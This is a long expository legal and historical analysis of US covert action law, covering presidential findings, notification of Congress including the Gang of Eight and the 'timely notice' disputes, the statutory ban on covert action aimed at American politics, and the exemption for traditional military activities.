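Lawyers review a draft finding several times before the President sees it. Usually, the CIA office that wants the operation drafts the text with agency lawyers. A panel of senior officials that includes the general counsel then examines it before the director sends it to the White House. There the legal adviser to the National Security Council reviews it with lawyers from other agencies, normally including the State, Defense and Justice departments, while senior policy officials debate whether the operation is wise. Under a 2008 amendment to Executive Order 12333, the council must give the President a recommendation, with any dissents, on every proposed covert action and must periodically review continuing ones for effectiveness and legality.

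The lawyers check that the finding meets the statutory conditions, that it covers what the operators intend to do, and that no other law or presidential order, such as the executive order banning assassination, forbids the plan. In 1962, by contrast, the CIA's general counsel recognized no limits on the agency's work beyond the broad terms of the NSC directive then in force, according to the Church Committee.

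Legal review did not prevent the Iran sales, however. The CIA's own general counsel wrote the retroactive finding, and Attorney General Edwin Meese supported the January one. Lawyers who draft for the operators also have a reason to prefer general wording, even though precise wording makes it easier to show what the President approved, because a finding that lists too few methods may leave officers without authority later.

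### Whether a signature makes presidents careful

The argument for making the President sign a finding has three premises, each only partly true: a signature proves that the President knew about the operation, a president who knew is responsible for it, and a president who expects to be held responsible will be more careful.

A president's signature on a finding proves that he knew what the document contained, but the document may include little detail about what the CIA will do. On September 17, 2001, President George W. Bush signed a memorandum of notification, the usual form for expanding an earlier finding, that let the CIA capture and detain people who posed a serious threat of violence to Americans or were planning terrorist attacks. The CIA used that authority to set up its secret prisons. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 study of the program, the memorandum did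 not mention interrogation. The study also reported that, according to CIA records, no CIA officer briefed Bush on the specific interrogation methods until April 2006. By then, the agency had used them on 38 of the 39 prisoners who were ever subjected to them. Bush, however, wrote in his memoirs that he had approved the methods, including waterboarding, years earlier.

The question of what the President knew had thus returned despite a signed document. The document proved that Bush had authorized detention, which was more than anyone could prove about Eisenhower and Lumumba, but for the most disputed part of the program historians again have to weigh a president's recollection against agency files. The Iran-Contra investigators had foreseen this problem, writing that operations must be fully reported and "not cloaked by broad Findings". The statute requires written notice to Congress of any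 "significant undertaking" under an existing finding, and the President must consider factors such as the risk to life when deciding what is significant. It does not expressly require him to sign a new finding for each such undertaking.

Holding a president responsible for a covert action he knew about has always been more a political matter than a legal one. The prosecutor in the Iran-Contra affair charged several officials but not Reagan, and in December 1992 President Bush pardoned six of the people involved, three of them from the CIA. Signing a finding is plainly an official act, and in *Trump v. United States* (2024) the Supreme Court further reduced the legal risk to presidents for such acts. It held that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using the core powers that the Constitution gives to the President alone, and at least presumptive immunity for his other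 official acts.

Whether the immunity would be absolute depends on an older dispute over who holds constitutional power over covert action. The executive branch has long claimed it as part of the President's own power. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence denied in 1988 that it was "an area of independent or exclusive presidential power", because Congress funds covert action and has war powers that it may affect. If the committee was right, a prosecutor could try to overcome the presumption of immunity, but would have to show that the prosecution would pose no danger of intruding on the functions of the executive branch. The Court also barred judges from examining a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official, so a finding signed for corrupt reasons would be hard to use against the president who signed it.

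The ruling does not protect subordinates, who can still be prosecuted unless the President pardons them. Congress can still impeach a president, and voters can punish him or his party. Prosecution, impeachment and punishment by voters all depend on someone outside the White House learning what the finding authorized. The signature cannot bring that about, though it makes blame easier to assign afterward.

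The claim that responsibility makes presidents more cautious is the hardest to test, because operations they refused to approve usually stay secret. The Senate committee cited Iran, arguing that Reagan misjudged the risks because he relied on a few advisers and shut out everyone else. Since Reagan did sign a finding, this example supports wider consultation more than it supports requiring a signature. Nixon knew what he had ordered in Chile without needing a document, and that knowledge did not restrain him.

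A signed finding also gives a president little reason to be cautious if he wants credit for the operation, and some presidents do. Reagan said in May 1987, during the Iran-Contra hearings, that supporting the Nicaraguan rebels had been "my idea to begin with". Barack Obama announced on television within hours of the bin Laden raid that he had ordered it, and Donald Trump publicly confirmed in October 2025 that he had authorized CIA operations in Venezuela.

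The requirement affects the President's subordinates more reliably than it affects the President. Helms and Harvey went ahead on what they took to be the President's wishes. In 1985, after a single flight had already landed, McMahon demanded a presidential signature before the CIA did anything more. The finding he got was bad, but he had asked for one because the law no longer let the CIA act on a hint of what the President wanted.

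## Who in Congress must be told, and when

Section 3093 requires the President to report each finding to Congress. In some circumstances he may tell fewer members than usual, or tell them late, but the statute does not let him withhold a finding from Congress permanently.

### Three levels of notice

Ordinarily the President must report a finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it and before the action begins.

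If the President determines that "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States" make it essential to limit access to the finding, he may report it to only eight members of Congress, known as the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. He may also include other congressional leaders.

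If he tells neither group beforehand, he must "fully inform" both committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why he gave no prior notice.

| Level | Who receives notice | When | What the President must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Both intelligence committees | Before the action starts | Nothing further |
| Restricted | The Gang of Eight | Before the action starts | Why he is limiting access, in writing, with a review every 180 days |
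| Late | Both intelligence committees | "In a timely fashion" | Why he gave no prior notice |

If a President starts a covert operation without telling Congress, the later notice apparently cannot be limited to the Gang of Eight. Cumming (2010), in *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*, points out that late notice must go to the full committees, even if the operation would have qualified for limited notice at the start. He infers that Congress had in mind a short period of extra secrecy.

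The statute does not define "extraordinary circumstances". The negotiators of the 1991 law explained in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991) that they intended Gang of Eight notification for actions so sensitive, or so dangerous to life, that "as few individuals as possible" should know of them. They also expected the President to limit knowledge within the executive branch in the same way. Congress put neither expectation into the statute, and the President decides whether the circumstances qualify.

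The statute sets a 48-hour deadline for writing up an emergency decision but no fixed deadline for notifying Congress.

### Duties after the first notice

The agencies involved must keep the committees "fully and currently informed" of covert actions, including significant failures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Procedures Under Which Congress Is To Be Informed*, Congress meant this phrase to require complete and timely notice, in as much detail as the committees may need.

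When reporting to Congress, the agencies may take into account the need to protect sensitive sources and methods "or other exceptionally sensitive matters". The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said in 1988 that the last phrase meant things like the operational details of military deployments, which the committee did not routinely need. The President's own duty to report a finding has no such qualification, so while an agency might withhold an informant's name, the President could not rely on this clause to withhold the finding.

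The same three levels of notice apply when the President reports a significant change in a covert action or a "significant undertaking" under an existing finding. In deciding whether an undertaking is significant, the U.S. Code requires him to consider whether it:

- involves a significant risk of loss of life;
- requires an expansion of existing authorities, including those for research, development or operations;
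- uses significant funds or other resources;
- requires notice under section 3094, which governs intelligence funding;
- creates a significant risk of disclosing intelligence sources or methods; or
- could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations if it leaked.

He has to consider all six factors, but the statute does not make any one of them decisive.

This duty grew out of the CIA's mining of Nicaraguan harbors in 1983 and 1984. According to *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2019), the finding for the Nicaragua program had indicated that no Americans would be involved, but CIA officers led the attacks. In June 1984 the CIA director, William Casey, signed an agreement with the Senate committee under which a step within an existing program could need its own prior notice, for instance because it was politically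 sensitive or involved US personnel. Congress put the duty into law in 1991 and added the six factors in 2010.

When the President reports a finding only to the Gang of Eight, he must also tell the other members of both intelligence committees that he has done so. He must give them a general description of the finding, as far as his reasons for secrecy allow, and keep a record of which members received it and when.

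Within 180 days of submitting his written reasons, the President must either give all members of both committees access to the finding or send the Gang of Eight a new statement that secrecy is still essential. The new statement starts another 180 days. The statute does not limit the number of renewals, so the President must reconsider the restriction periodically but is never required to lift it.

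### A finding on the calendar

Suppose the President signs a finding on March 1, 2027, that lets the CIA secretly supply money and communications equipment to dissidents in a hostile country. He thinks a leak could get them killed, so he chooses restricted notice.

On March 3 the President sends the finding to the Gang of Eight with his written reasons for limiting access. Each committee chairman gets a signed copy. The other committee members learn that the finding exists and get a general description of it, such as "support for a political movement abroad." The statute sets no deadline for telling them, but in this example he tells them the same day. The CIA starts work on March 10.

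In June the CIA plans to smuggle the dissidents' leader across the border. The finding already covers this, but the journey puts lives at risk, and the President decides that it is a significant undertaking. On June 14, before the attempt, he sends written notice to the same eight members, including his reasons for again limiting notice to them.

The first review of the finding is due by August 30, 180 days after the President submitted his reasons, not after he signed. He keeps the restriction and sends a new statement that day. The notice about the border crossing has its own deadline, December 11. The second review of the finding is due by February 26, 2028. By then the operation has run for almost a year, and most members of the intelligence committees may still know only the general description. The President can renew the restriction again.

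### Notice without consent

Congress has no statutory power to veto a covert action. According to Cumming, Senator Howard Baker secured a clause in the 1980 law making clear that the intelligence committees do not have to approve an operation before it starts. In 1988 the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence acknowledged that a President could go ahead "even in the face of unanimous disapproval from the Committee", and said it wanted "only an effective voice in the process".

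Members can object privately, which may lead a President to reconsider. They can also try to cut off funding, though usually not before the operation begins, because a new covert action generally draws on the CIA's Reserve for Contingencies, which Congress fills each year without approving the particular operations it will pay for. Congress can try to cut off funding when the CIA asks it to refill the reserve. Agencies may not spend money on an intelligence activity for which Congress has denied funds.

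This power is harder to use after restricted notice, because the Gang of Eight would have to persuade the committees to withhold money for an operation that most committee members knew little about. Representative Jane Harman complained in 2006 that members who received such briefings could not take notes, consult their lawyers or discuss the matter with committee colleagues.

These limits may come more from custom than from law. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* reports a Congressional Research Service finding that arguably no statute restricts the committees' leaders in sharing such information with their members. The sponsors of the 1980 law expected the Gang of Eight to decide when the full committees should learn of an operation, under procedures that the committees would write. In 2010 Cumming found no such procedures in the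 committees' rules, but members of Congress described some informal ones, which the executive branch had apparently insisted on.

### The 1980 act

Under the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974, the executive branch reported the CIA's covert actions to as many as eight committees. In April 1980 President Carter tried to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling Congress beforehand, because he feared a leak. The CIA director, Stansfield Turner, briefed the intelligence committees afterwards.

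Most members reportedly understood the decision, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, worried that it showed distrust of the committees. He suggested that future administrations tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". The Gang of Eight was thus meant to give Congress some notice in cases where it might otherwise have had none.

The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 cut the number of committees that had to be told about covert action from eight to two. It also required all agencies engaged in intelligence work to keep those two informed, and normally to tell them about significant activities in advance. The Senate passed it 89 to 1. The dissenter, William Proxmire, thought it contained a loophole that "really ends any kind of effective reporting requirement".

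The act deliberately left a constitutional dispute unresolved. It required prior notice only as far as was consistent with the constitutional powers of the President and Congress, and the two branches disagreed about what those powers were. A separate clause, without that qualification, required the President to give "timely" notice whenever he had not given prior notice. The next dispute was over how long he could wait under that clause.

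### The 1986 opinion on "timely" notice

After the arms sales to Iran became public in November 1986, Attorney General Edwin Meese asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether President Reagan had lawfully kept them from Congress. Charles Cooper, who headed the office, concluded that Reagan had.

In the Justice Department's *The President's Compliance with the "Timely Notification" Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986), Cooper argued that the Constitution places secret diplomacy and intelligence operations at the core of the President's executive power. A law that infringed this power would be void, he reasoned, so lawyers should read any ambiguous law to leave the President as much discretion as possible. He considered "timely" ambiguous. Elsewhere the same section used the stricter phrase "fully and currently informed", which the Senate committee had taken to require notice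 without delay. Cooper added that the President's power to withhold prior notice would be meaningless if he could not stay silent at least until the operation ended. He concluded that the President had "virtually unfettered discretion to choose the right moment" to notify Congress.

The last step is weak, because a President planning a two-day rescue would gain a good deal from being allowed to tell Congress on the third day. Cooper also quoted an awkward exchange from the 1980 debate, in which Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the bill, said that a President might claim constitutional authority to withhold prior notice but "would not be able to claim the identical authority to withhold timely notice". Cooper concluded from this only that the timely notice requirement was an additional limit on the President, which lawyers should read narrowly. He admitted in a footnote that he had worked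 under urgent time pressure and had not analyzed all the arguments on both sides.

His better argument was that a fixed deadline might expire in the middle of a long operation, when disclosure could still wreck it. To address that risk, the law allowed the president to notify only the Gang of Eight, but Reagan had not told them either.

### The attempt to set a 48-hour limit

In 1987 members of both houses introduced bills to replace the requirement for "timely" notice with a 48-hour deadline. Reagan offered to meet that deadline in all but the most exceptional circumstances. His new directive on covert action required a National Security Council group to reconsider any delay at least every ten days, but the group could keep extending the delay.

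The Senate bill, sponsored by William Cohen, allowed no exceptions to the deadline. To address the concern about leaks, it would have let the President tell only the four party leaders in the gravest cases, if he personally reconsidered the restriction each week. Cooper testified that even this was unconstitutional, because a President might be unable to do his duty if he had to inform Congress within a fixed time. The Senate committee replied that Congress could not do its duty either if it did not know what was happening.

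John McMahon, the former CIA deputy director who had demanded a finding for the Iran flights, supported the deadline in Cohen's bill. Former CIA directors Stansfield Turner and William Colby opposed a similar House bill. The Senate passed Cohen's bill by 79 votes to 19 in March 1988, but the House never voted on its own version.

Cohen tried again in April 1989 with a softer offer to the new President, George H. W. Bush. Cohen would drop his plan to restrict the CIA's reserve fund if the administration withdrew Cooper's opinion and returned to reading "timely" as "within a few days." William Barr, Cooper's successor, drafted a reply defending the opinion. Another draft White House letter, for Bush to sign, expressed "great regret" that the two sides could not agree.

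They reached a deal that October. The Senate committee dropped the 48-hour requirement from an intelligence funding bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House, Senators Said to Agree on Covert Policy*. In return, the White House wrote to the committee's chairman, David Boren, on October 30, 1989, that Bush expected to give prior notice in almost all cases and notice "within a few days" in the others. If he waited longer, he would be relying on his constitutional authority. The letter quoted Cooper's opinion without withdrawing it.

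### The 1990 veto and the 1991 compromise

The deal broke down a year later over a congressional report. In *Memorandum of Disapproval for the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, Bush (1990) complained that the negotiators' joint statement defined "timely" as "within a few days" without exception. He considered this unconstitutional and a departure from what he had agreed with the committees, so he refused to sign the bill. Conner notes in *Intelligence Oversight* that no President had vetoed an intelligence authorization bill before.

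Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi trace the veto to advice from Dick Cheney, then Secretary of Defense, who objected to fixed deadlines for notice. Cheney's advice may have mattered, but Bush's memorandum put the clause on requests to third parties first and the dispute over notice second.

The 1991 law kept the words "in a timely fashion". In their new joint statement, the negotiators again rejected Cooper's opinion and took the phrase to mean "within a few days". This time they printed one of Bush's letters in full and conceded that their reading could not bind him if the Constitution allowed him to wait longer. They wrote that only the courts could settle that constitutional question.

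In *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, Bush (1991) welcomed the timing provision, which he read as making no substantive change to existing law. He repeated that he would follow his 1989 letters, and he reserved constitutional authority to withhold information whose disclosure could seriously harm foreign relations or national security.

If the President in the invented case had told nobody before the CIA began work on March 10, he would have to inform both committees by about mid-March under the negotiators' reading. Under Cooper's reading, he could wait until the operation ended, which might take years. The negotiators' reading fits the 1980 debate better, and Bush said he would normally follow it. But his letters described only his own intentions, and a later President could still claim a constitutional right to wait.

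### The 2010 changes

By 2009 Congress had grown more concerned about how Presidents used restricted notice. The House intelligence committee voted to let each committee decide whether to withhold a finding from some of its members. The House committee's Republican minority warned of a constitutional deadlock if the President disagreed. In July 2009 the Obama administration threatened a veto because the change would remove an established means of protecting the most sensitive operations.

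The law Congress passed in 2010 still let the President decide whether to restrict access, but made him explain and document the decision. It introduced the 180-day review, the general description for members left out, and the record of who had received notice. It also required written notice of findings and significant changes, and written reasons for restricting access. The earlier text had required reasons but did not say they had to be in writing.

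The House committee had also wanted to let a member formally object to a covert action. The Director of National Intelligence would have had to pass the objection to the President within 48 hours. Section 3093 contains no such procedure, so a member who objects has to find another way to reach the President.

### The Gang of Four

The executive branch sometimes briefs an even smaller group, made up of the chairman and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. These "Gang of Four" briefings usually cover sensitive intelligence collection, such as a secret surveillance program, rather than covert action. DeVine finds no basis for the practice in statute or in either committee's rules. The committees have reportedly accepted it as a way to reduce the risk of leaks.

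For intelligence activities other than covert action, the law requires agency heads to keep the committees "fully and currently informed". An intelligence community directive generally gives an agency 14 days to notify them after deciding that an activity is significant enough to report.

The George W. Bush administration first disclosed the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance program only to the Gang of Four and later briefed more members. At their 2009 confirmation hearings, Dennis Blair, the nominee for Director of National Intelligence, and Leon Panetta, the nominee for CIA director, criticized the restrictions on notice of the program. Blair said the law allowed notice to be limited to the Gang of Eight only for covert action, and that the restrictions had kept the committees from conducting oversight. Section 3093's safeguards for restricted notice also apply only to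 covert action, so the section gives committee members left out of a Gang of Four briefing no right to a general description and does not require the President to review the restriction after 180 days.

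## The ban on covert action aimed at politics in the United States

Section 3093(f) of Title 50 prohibits any covert action that "is intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". Neither a presidential finding nor the consent of the intelligence committees can lift the ban. Most other rules on covert action concern how the President approves an operation and whom he tells.

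### What the sentence forbids

The ban, like the definition of covert action, depends on intent. It covers an operation meant to influence American voters even if no voter notices it, but not one that shifts American opinion by accident.

The ban does not specify how large the domestic aim must be. Elsewhere in the same section, Congress exempted activities whose "primary purpose" is to gather intelligence, but it did not include a primary-purpose test in the ban. On the plainest reading, even a secondary aim of influencing Americans makes an operation illegal.

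The words "United States" must modify all four nouns that follow. If "policies" stood alone, the ban would cover foreign governments' policies and rule out much covert action. The statute doesn't define any of the four nouns. "Political processes" presumably means elections and the work of legislatures, and "policies" would add decisions inside the executive branch.

The ban on influencing "media" covers some operations that the ban on influencing "public opinion" does not. According to the Senate Church Committee's 1976 report on foreign intelligence, the CIA once considered placing propaganda in a major American newspaper so that Latin American outlets could reprint it. The files do not show that the newspaper's executive agreed. Such a plan would be meant to influence an American newspaper's contents even if the CIA did not care what American readers thought.

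The ban in section 3093(f) also does not literally cover a secret operation aimed only at American politics, because covert action is defined as activity meant to influence conditions abroad. The ban applies to operations that have both a foreign and a domestic aim. A finding could not authorize a purely domestic operation, because findings must support foreign policy objectives, but the prohibition itself has to come from other laws. Eric Rosenbach and Aki Peritz write in the Belfer Center's *Covert Action* that American law prohibits using intelligence agencies to influence domestic media and opinion. Their description fairly reflects what Congress wanted, but it is broader than the text of section 3093(f).

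### The abuses of the 1950s to the 1970s

The CIA's propaganda program came closest to what the ban describes. The U.S. Senate report found that by the end of 1967 the agency had produced, subsidized or sponsored well over a thousand books, about a quarter of them in English. Usually the author did not know about the subsidy. Two major American magazines condensed one of the books, about a student from a developing country who had studied in a communist country, and according to a CIA record it had "a high impact in the U.S." At least once, a writer under contract to the CIA reviewed one of the agency's books in the *New York Times*.

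The CIA also had covert relationships with about 50 American journalists or employees of American media organizations in February 1976, when it announced that it would stop paying accredited correspondents. Fewer than half of those relationships ended under the new rule. *The CIA and the Media* (Bernstein, 1977) put the number of journalists at more than 400 over 25 years. The figures are compatible because the committee counted relationships at a single moment. The CIA used many of these people to gather information or to give its officers cover, so neither figure is a count of propagandists.

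From 1952 to 1967 the CIA secretly funded the international work of the National Student Association, a federation of American student governments, so that the association could compete with Soviet-backed groups abroad. The funding also gave the agency some influence at home, where it used summer seminars to identify promising students and promote their candidacies for office in the association.

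The books, planted articles and student funding were covert action with effects in the United States, whereas Operation CHAOS was domestic spying. The CIA started it in 1967 to look for foreign links to American protest movements. The Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed to investigate the CIA's activities at home, reported that over six years the operation compiled about 13,000 files, including 7,200 on American citizens, and indexed the names of more than 300,000 people and organizations. The Church Committee (1976) reported that the CIA also opened and photographed nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973 and used them to build an index of almost 1.5 million names.

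Section 3093(f) would not have stopped CHAOS or the mail opening, because both were mainly efforts to collect information rather than to influence anyone. The Fourth Amendment, the postal laws and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 govern that kind of work, and executive orders also limit the collection of information about Americans.

Through COINTELPRO, the FBI tried to influence American politics from 1956 to 1971. In more than 2,300 actions, agents sent anonymous letters, planted hostile news stories and set members of political groups against one another. Their targets ranged from the Communist Party to the Ku Klux Klan and civil rights organizations. The Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* calls these operations "covert action programs against American citizens". They fit the ordinary meaning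 of covert action but not the legal definition, because the FBI was trying to change conditions at home. Section 3093(f) therefore does not cover what was probably the government's largest secret campaign against American political groups. The constitutional protection of speech and the Attorney General's guidelines for the FBI restrain such work today.

The CIA's help to the Watergate burglars falls outside the ban for the same reason. In the summer of 1971, at the White House's request, the agency gave false papers, a disguise and a camera to E. Howard Hunt, a retired officer who had handled its contacts with American publishers. Hunt used them to prepare a burglary at the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the man who leaked the Pentagon's secret history of the Vietnam War. The following year he helped organize the Watergate break-in. The CIA had ended its help in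 August 1971, before either burglary, and investigators found no evidence that it knew what Hunt was planning.

### The 1947 bar and the executive orders

Congress had tried to keep the CIA out of domestic affairs from the start. The National Security Act of 1947 denied the agency any "police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal-security functions". This bar covers only the CIA, whereas section 3093(f) binds every agency. The 1947 bar also did little about propaganda that reached Americans, because reviewing a book, unlike keeping files on antiwar protesters, does not look like an internal security function.

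The wording of the present ban appears to date from 1981. President Carter's executive order of January 1978 required covert action, which it called "special activities", to be "conducted abroad", and it did not mention American politics. President Reagan's Executive Order 12333, of December 1981, dropped that requirement and said only that special activities must support foreign policy objectives abroad. It also added that they "are not intended to influence" the same four things that the statute now lists. The two changes are probably connected, because once part of a covert action could take place on American soil, it made sense to specify that Americans could not be its target.

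Reagan's wording, however, was part of the definition of a special activity. An operation aimed at American politics fell outside that definition, so neither the order's permission for special activities nor its requirement of a finding applied to it. Congress turned the words into a separate prohibition in *Public Law 102-88*, which became law on August 14, 1991. The negotiators' explanation of the bill, the *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference*, lists the ban among the requirements that the bill would put into statute for the first time and describes it as a limit on what a finding may authorize. The statute goes further and forbids the conduct itself, whether or not a finding exists. In 2008 President George W. Bush added the statute's sentence to Executive Order 12333.

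Two other clauses of Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, support the ban. One forbids agencies to ask anyone else to do what the order prohibits, so since 2008 the CIA has been barred from asking a friendly foreign service to run a banned operation for it. The other forbids people working for an intelligence agency to secretly take part in an American organization to influence it, except in lawful FBI investigations or when the group is made up mainly of foreigners and acts for a foreign power.

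The clause on organizations might not have prevented the CIA's arrangement with the National Student Association. The clause applies when people hide their intelligence connection from the organization's "appropriate officials", but the CIA briefed the association's president and its vice president for international affairs every year, and they then signed secrecy agreements.

### Propaganda that returns home

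After *Ramparts* magazine exposed the student funding in 1967, Desmond FitzGerald, who ran the CIA's covert operations, ordered his officers to stop publishing books, magazines and newspapers in the United States. He added that some domestic "fallout" from foreign publications the agency supported was "inevitable and consequently permissible". Section 3093(f) takes much the same approach.

The U.S. Senate report gives several examples of such fallout. During the CIA's propaganda campaign against Salvador Allende in September 1970, an internal summary listed Latin American cities where the press was repeating the agency's themes and noted that items had also appeared in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. More than 30 American newspapers subscribed to a CIA-owned news service in Europe. To limit the damage, the agency told a senior official at each of the major papers that it controlled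 two European news services, but the papers' readers did not know.

In 1974 and 1975 the CIA paid $170,000 a year toward the publications of an institution the agency had inspired in Vietnam. The Vietnamese embassy in Washington sent the institution's magazine to every member of Congress while Congress was debating the war. CIA records indicated that the agency had not intended to direct propaganda at the United States. If that was true, section 3093(f) would have allowed the payments.

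The CIA's books on China in the 1960s are a harder case. The agency described some of them in its records as circulating "principally in the U.S. as a prelude to later distribution abroad". Hunt testified that the officials who approved such projects reasoned that the ultimate target was foreign, though he doubted that many of the books had much effect abroad. That argument would be weak under the present ban, because if the CIA plans to distribute a book to Americans first, it intends to reach them, even if its ultimate target is foreign.

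The main criticism of the intent test is that it lets an agency knowingly mislead Americans as long as that is not its aim. Americans who read a planted story are equally deceived whatever the agency intended, and they cannot discount the story because they do not know who is behind it.

Defenders reply that a test based on effects would end most propaganda abroad. In 1975, a former senior CIA official told the Church Committee that nobody could confine a story to the country where the agency had planted it, and that the United States would be foolish to give up the technique. The internet has since made stories harder to confine, and a false one in English, Spanish or Arabic will almost certainly reach some Americans.

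The reply is convincing against a ban on every domestic effect, but a rule could be stricter than the present one without going that far. In 1973 William Colby, then CIA director, ruled out any activity with "a risk of influencing domestic public opinion, either directly or indirectly". That is stricter than the statute, and the magazine from Vietnam still reached Congress while his rule was in force. The CIA had a more practical rule for propaganda that it disguised as the work of an enemy. If the material might mislead senior American officials, the operators had to warn the agency's analysts and the other intelligence agencies. The U.S. Senate report noted that nothing similar protected Congress or the public. A law could require officials to estimate an operation's domestic effects before it starts, and to limit them, without forbidding propaganda abroad.

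### A finding meant to sway Congress

Suppose Congress is about to vote on aid to a friendly government that is fighting rebels. The President signs a finding that authorizes the CIA to plant forged documents in that country's newspapers, purporting to show that a hostile power arms the rebels. He wants to discredit the rebels locally, but he expects American reporters to repeat the story before the vote.

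The plan counts as covert action because it has a foreign aim, but its domestic aim makes it illegal. The President may openly ask Congress for the aid, and the CIA director may testify in favor of it, but neither may secretly fabricate the evidence. The domestic aim would be hard to prove, because the finding would probably mention only the rebels, and a lawyer or committee member who read it would have no reason to suspect anything else.

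A president might approve a sound operation shortly before an election partly because its success would help him win. The statute does not distinguish between the aim of an operation and the motives of the person who approves it. The ban is more workable if it is read to depend on what the operation is designed to do, since almost any success abroad helps a president at home.

Other laws can prohibit domestic propaganda that section 3093(f) might not cover. During the Reagan administration's campaign for the Nicaraguan rebels, a State Department office paid consultants who wrote newspaper articles supporting the administration's policy without disclosing the government's role. In 1987 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the State Department office had engaged in "prohibited, covert propaganda activities", citing a clause in the spending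 laws against unauthorized publicity and propaganda. Section 3093(f) did not yet exist, and it might not have applied, because the articles were meant to change opinion in the United States and affected Nicaragua only through Congress.

### Military influence campaigns online

Reuters reported in June 2024 that the US military had used fake social media accounts to turn Filipinos against China's Sinovac Covid-19 vaccine. The campaign ran from spring 2020 to mid-2021. Reuters identified at least 300 accounts on Twitter, now X, that posed as Filipinos. Many used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". The military later extended the campaign to Central Asia and the Middle East, where posts suggested that the vaccine contained pork gelatin and was therefore forbidden to Muslims. A Pentagon official acknowledged to Reuters that the military had disparaged the vaccine.

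The campaign tried to influence conditions abroad while hiding its sponsor, so it met the basic definition of covert action. But a 2019 law treats clandestine military operations "in the information environment" as traditional military activities, which the definition excludes. The campaign therefore needed no finding, and section 3093(f) did not apply to it.

A similar CIA operation came under different rules. Reuters reported in March 2024 that President Trump had authorized the CIA in 2019 to use false identities online to turn Chinese opinion against the government in Beijing. That was covert action, so it required a finding and had to comply with the ban.

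The vaccine campaign would probably have passed the test in section 3093(f) anyway, because its targets were foreigners. But its posts were on an American platform, where Filipino Americans deciding whether to get vaccinated could read them. It is unclear how much influence such campaigns have in the United States. In 2022 the Stanford Internet Observatory and the research company Graphika studied another set of fake pro-American accounts and found that most of the posts drew only a handful of likes or shares. Meta later linked some of those accounts to people associated with the US military.

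Section 2241a of Title 10 separately forbids the Pentagon to spend money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless another law specifically authorizes it. This ban covers open as well as secret work, so in that respect it is broader than section 3093(f). But it also depends on purpose, so a military campaign aimed at readers in Manila would not violate it even if the posts spread to California.

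### Who could enforce the ban

The lawyers who review draft findings are the first check on compliance with the ban. A finding that approved an operation aimed at American politics would be invalid to that extent, because it would authorize an action that violates a statute. Spending money on the operation would then arguably violate section 3094 as well.

The President must also report illegal intelligence activities to the intelligence committees, together with any corrective action. Earlier law had placed a qualified version of this duty on the CIA director and agency heads, so the Senate Intelligence Committee explained in 1991 that it wanted to place the duty on the President without qualification. The requirement should work well when an agency breaks the ban on its own. It is much less likely to work when the President ordered the operation to help himself, since he would have to report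 his own offense. The opposing party's leaders in the Gang of Eight would have strong reason to object, but they could do so only if the finding or a leak revealed the domestic aim.

Inspectors general and the Intelligence Oversight Board can investigate. Under the 1978 executive order, the board had three members from outside the government, who reported questionable activities to the President and the Attorney General. Its members still serve at the President's discretion. Section 3093(f) carries no criminal penalty, so a prosecutor would have to charge a separate offense, such as fraud or illegal surveillance.

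Private citizens have little chance of enforcing the ban in court. Section 3093(f) does not give them a right to sue, and Executive Order 12333 expressly creates no rights for anyone. They would also have to show that a secret operation had harmed them personally. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a suit over Army surveillance of civilians because the plaintiffs claimed only that the surveillance's existence had discouraged them from speaking. No court appears to have applied section 3093(f) to an actual operation.

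The press has had more effect than any of these. In March 1967, six weeks after the student funding became public, President Johnson adopted a policy against covert support for American educational and voluntary organizations. While *Ramparts* was preparing its story, the CIA had worked with the FBI to compile reports on the magazine's editors and staff, and assigned an officer to propose "counteraction".

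## Secret military operations that need no finding

An operation can meet the basic definition of covert action and still need no finding, because Congress exempted "traditional" military activities and routine support for them. Section 3093 includes this exemption but doesn't explain it. Committee reports that Congress and the White House negotiated in 1990 and 1991 do. Whether an operation qualifies depends on who commands it, what fighting it leads up to or accompanies, and how much the government intends to admit.

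### How the exemption took shape

Executive Order 12333 extended the finding requirement beyond the CIA. Chesney notes that this raised the question of whether every unacknowledged military operation needed a finding.

The Senate intelligence committee's 1990 bill exempted traditional military activities but did not define them. In its report on the bill, the committee wrote that the exemption would "encompass almost every use of uniformed military forces", including hostage rescues, the capture of a known terrorist abroad and operations against drug traffickers. But the committee assumed that American responsibility "would be apparent or acknowledged at the time of the military operation". An operation could therefore qualify even if nobody noticed it, but not if the government meant never to acknowledge it. Chesney points out that this made the exemption redundant, since an operation the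 government is willing to acknowledge is not covert action.

Pentagon officials feared that the bill would cover work that neither branch had treated as covert action, such as strategic deception, some peacetime psychological operations and some advance support for possible military operations. That fall, House and Senate negotiators kept the exemption's wording but rewrote the explanation of it. Under the new explanation, an unacknowledged operation could qualify if military personnel carried it out under an American military commander, and if an open American military operation was already under way or would follow immediately. President Bush vetoed the bill, mainly for other reasons.

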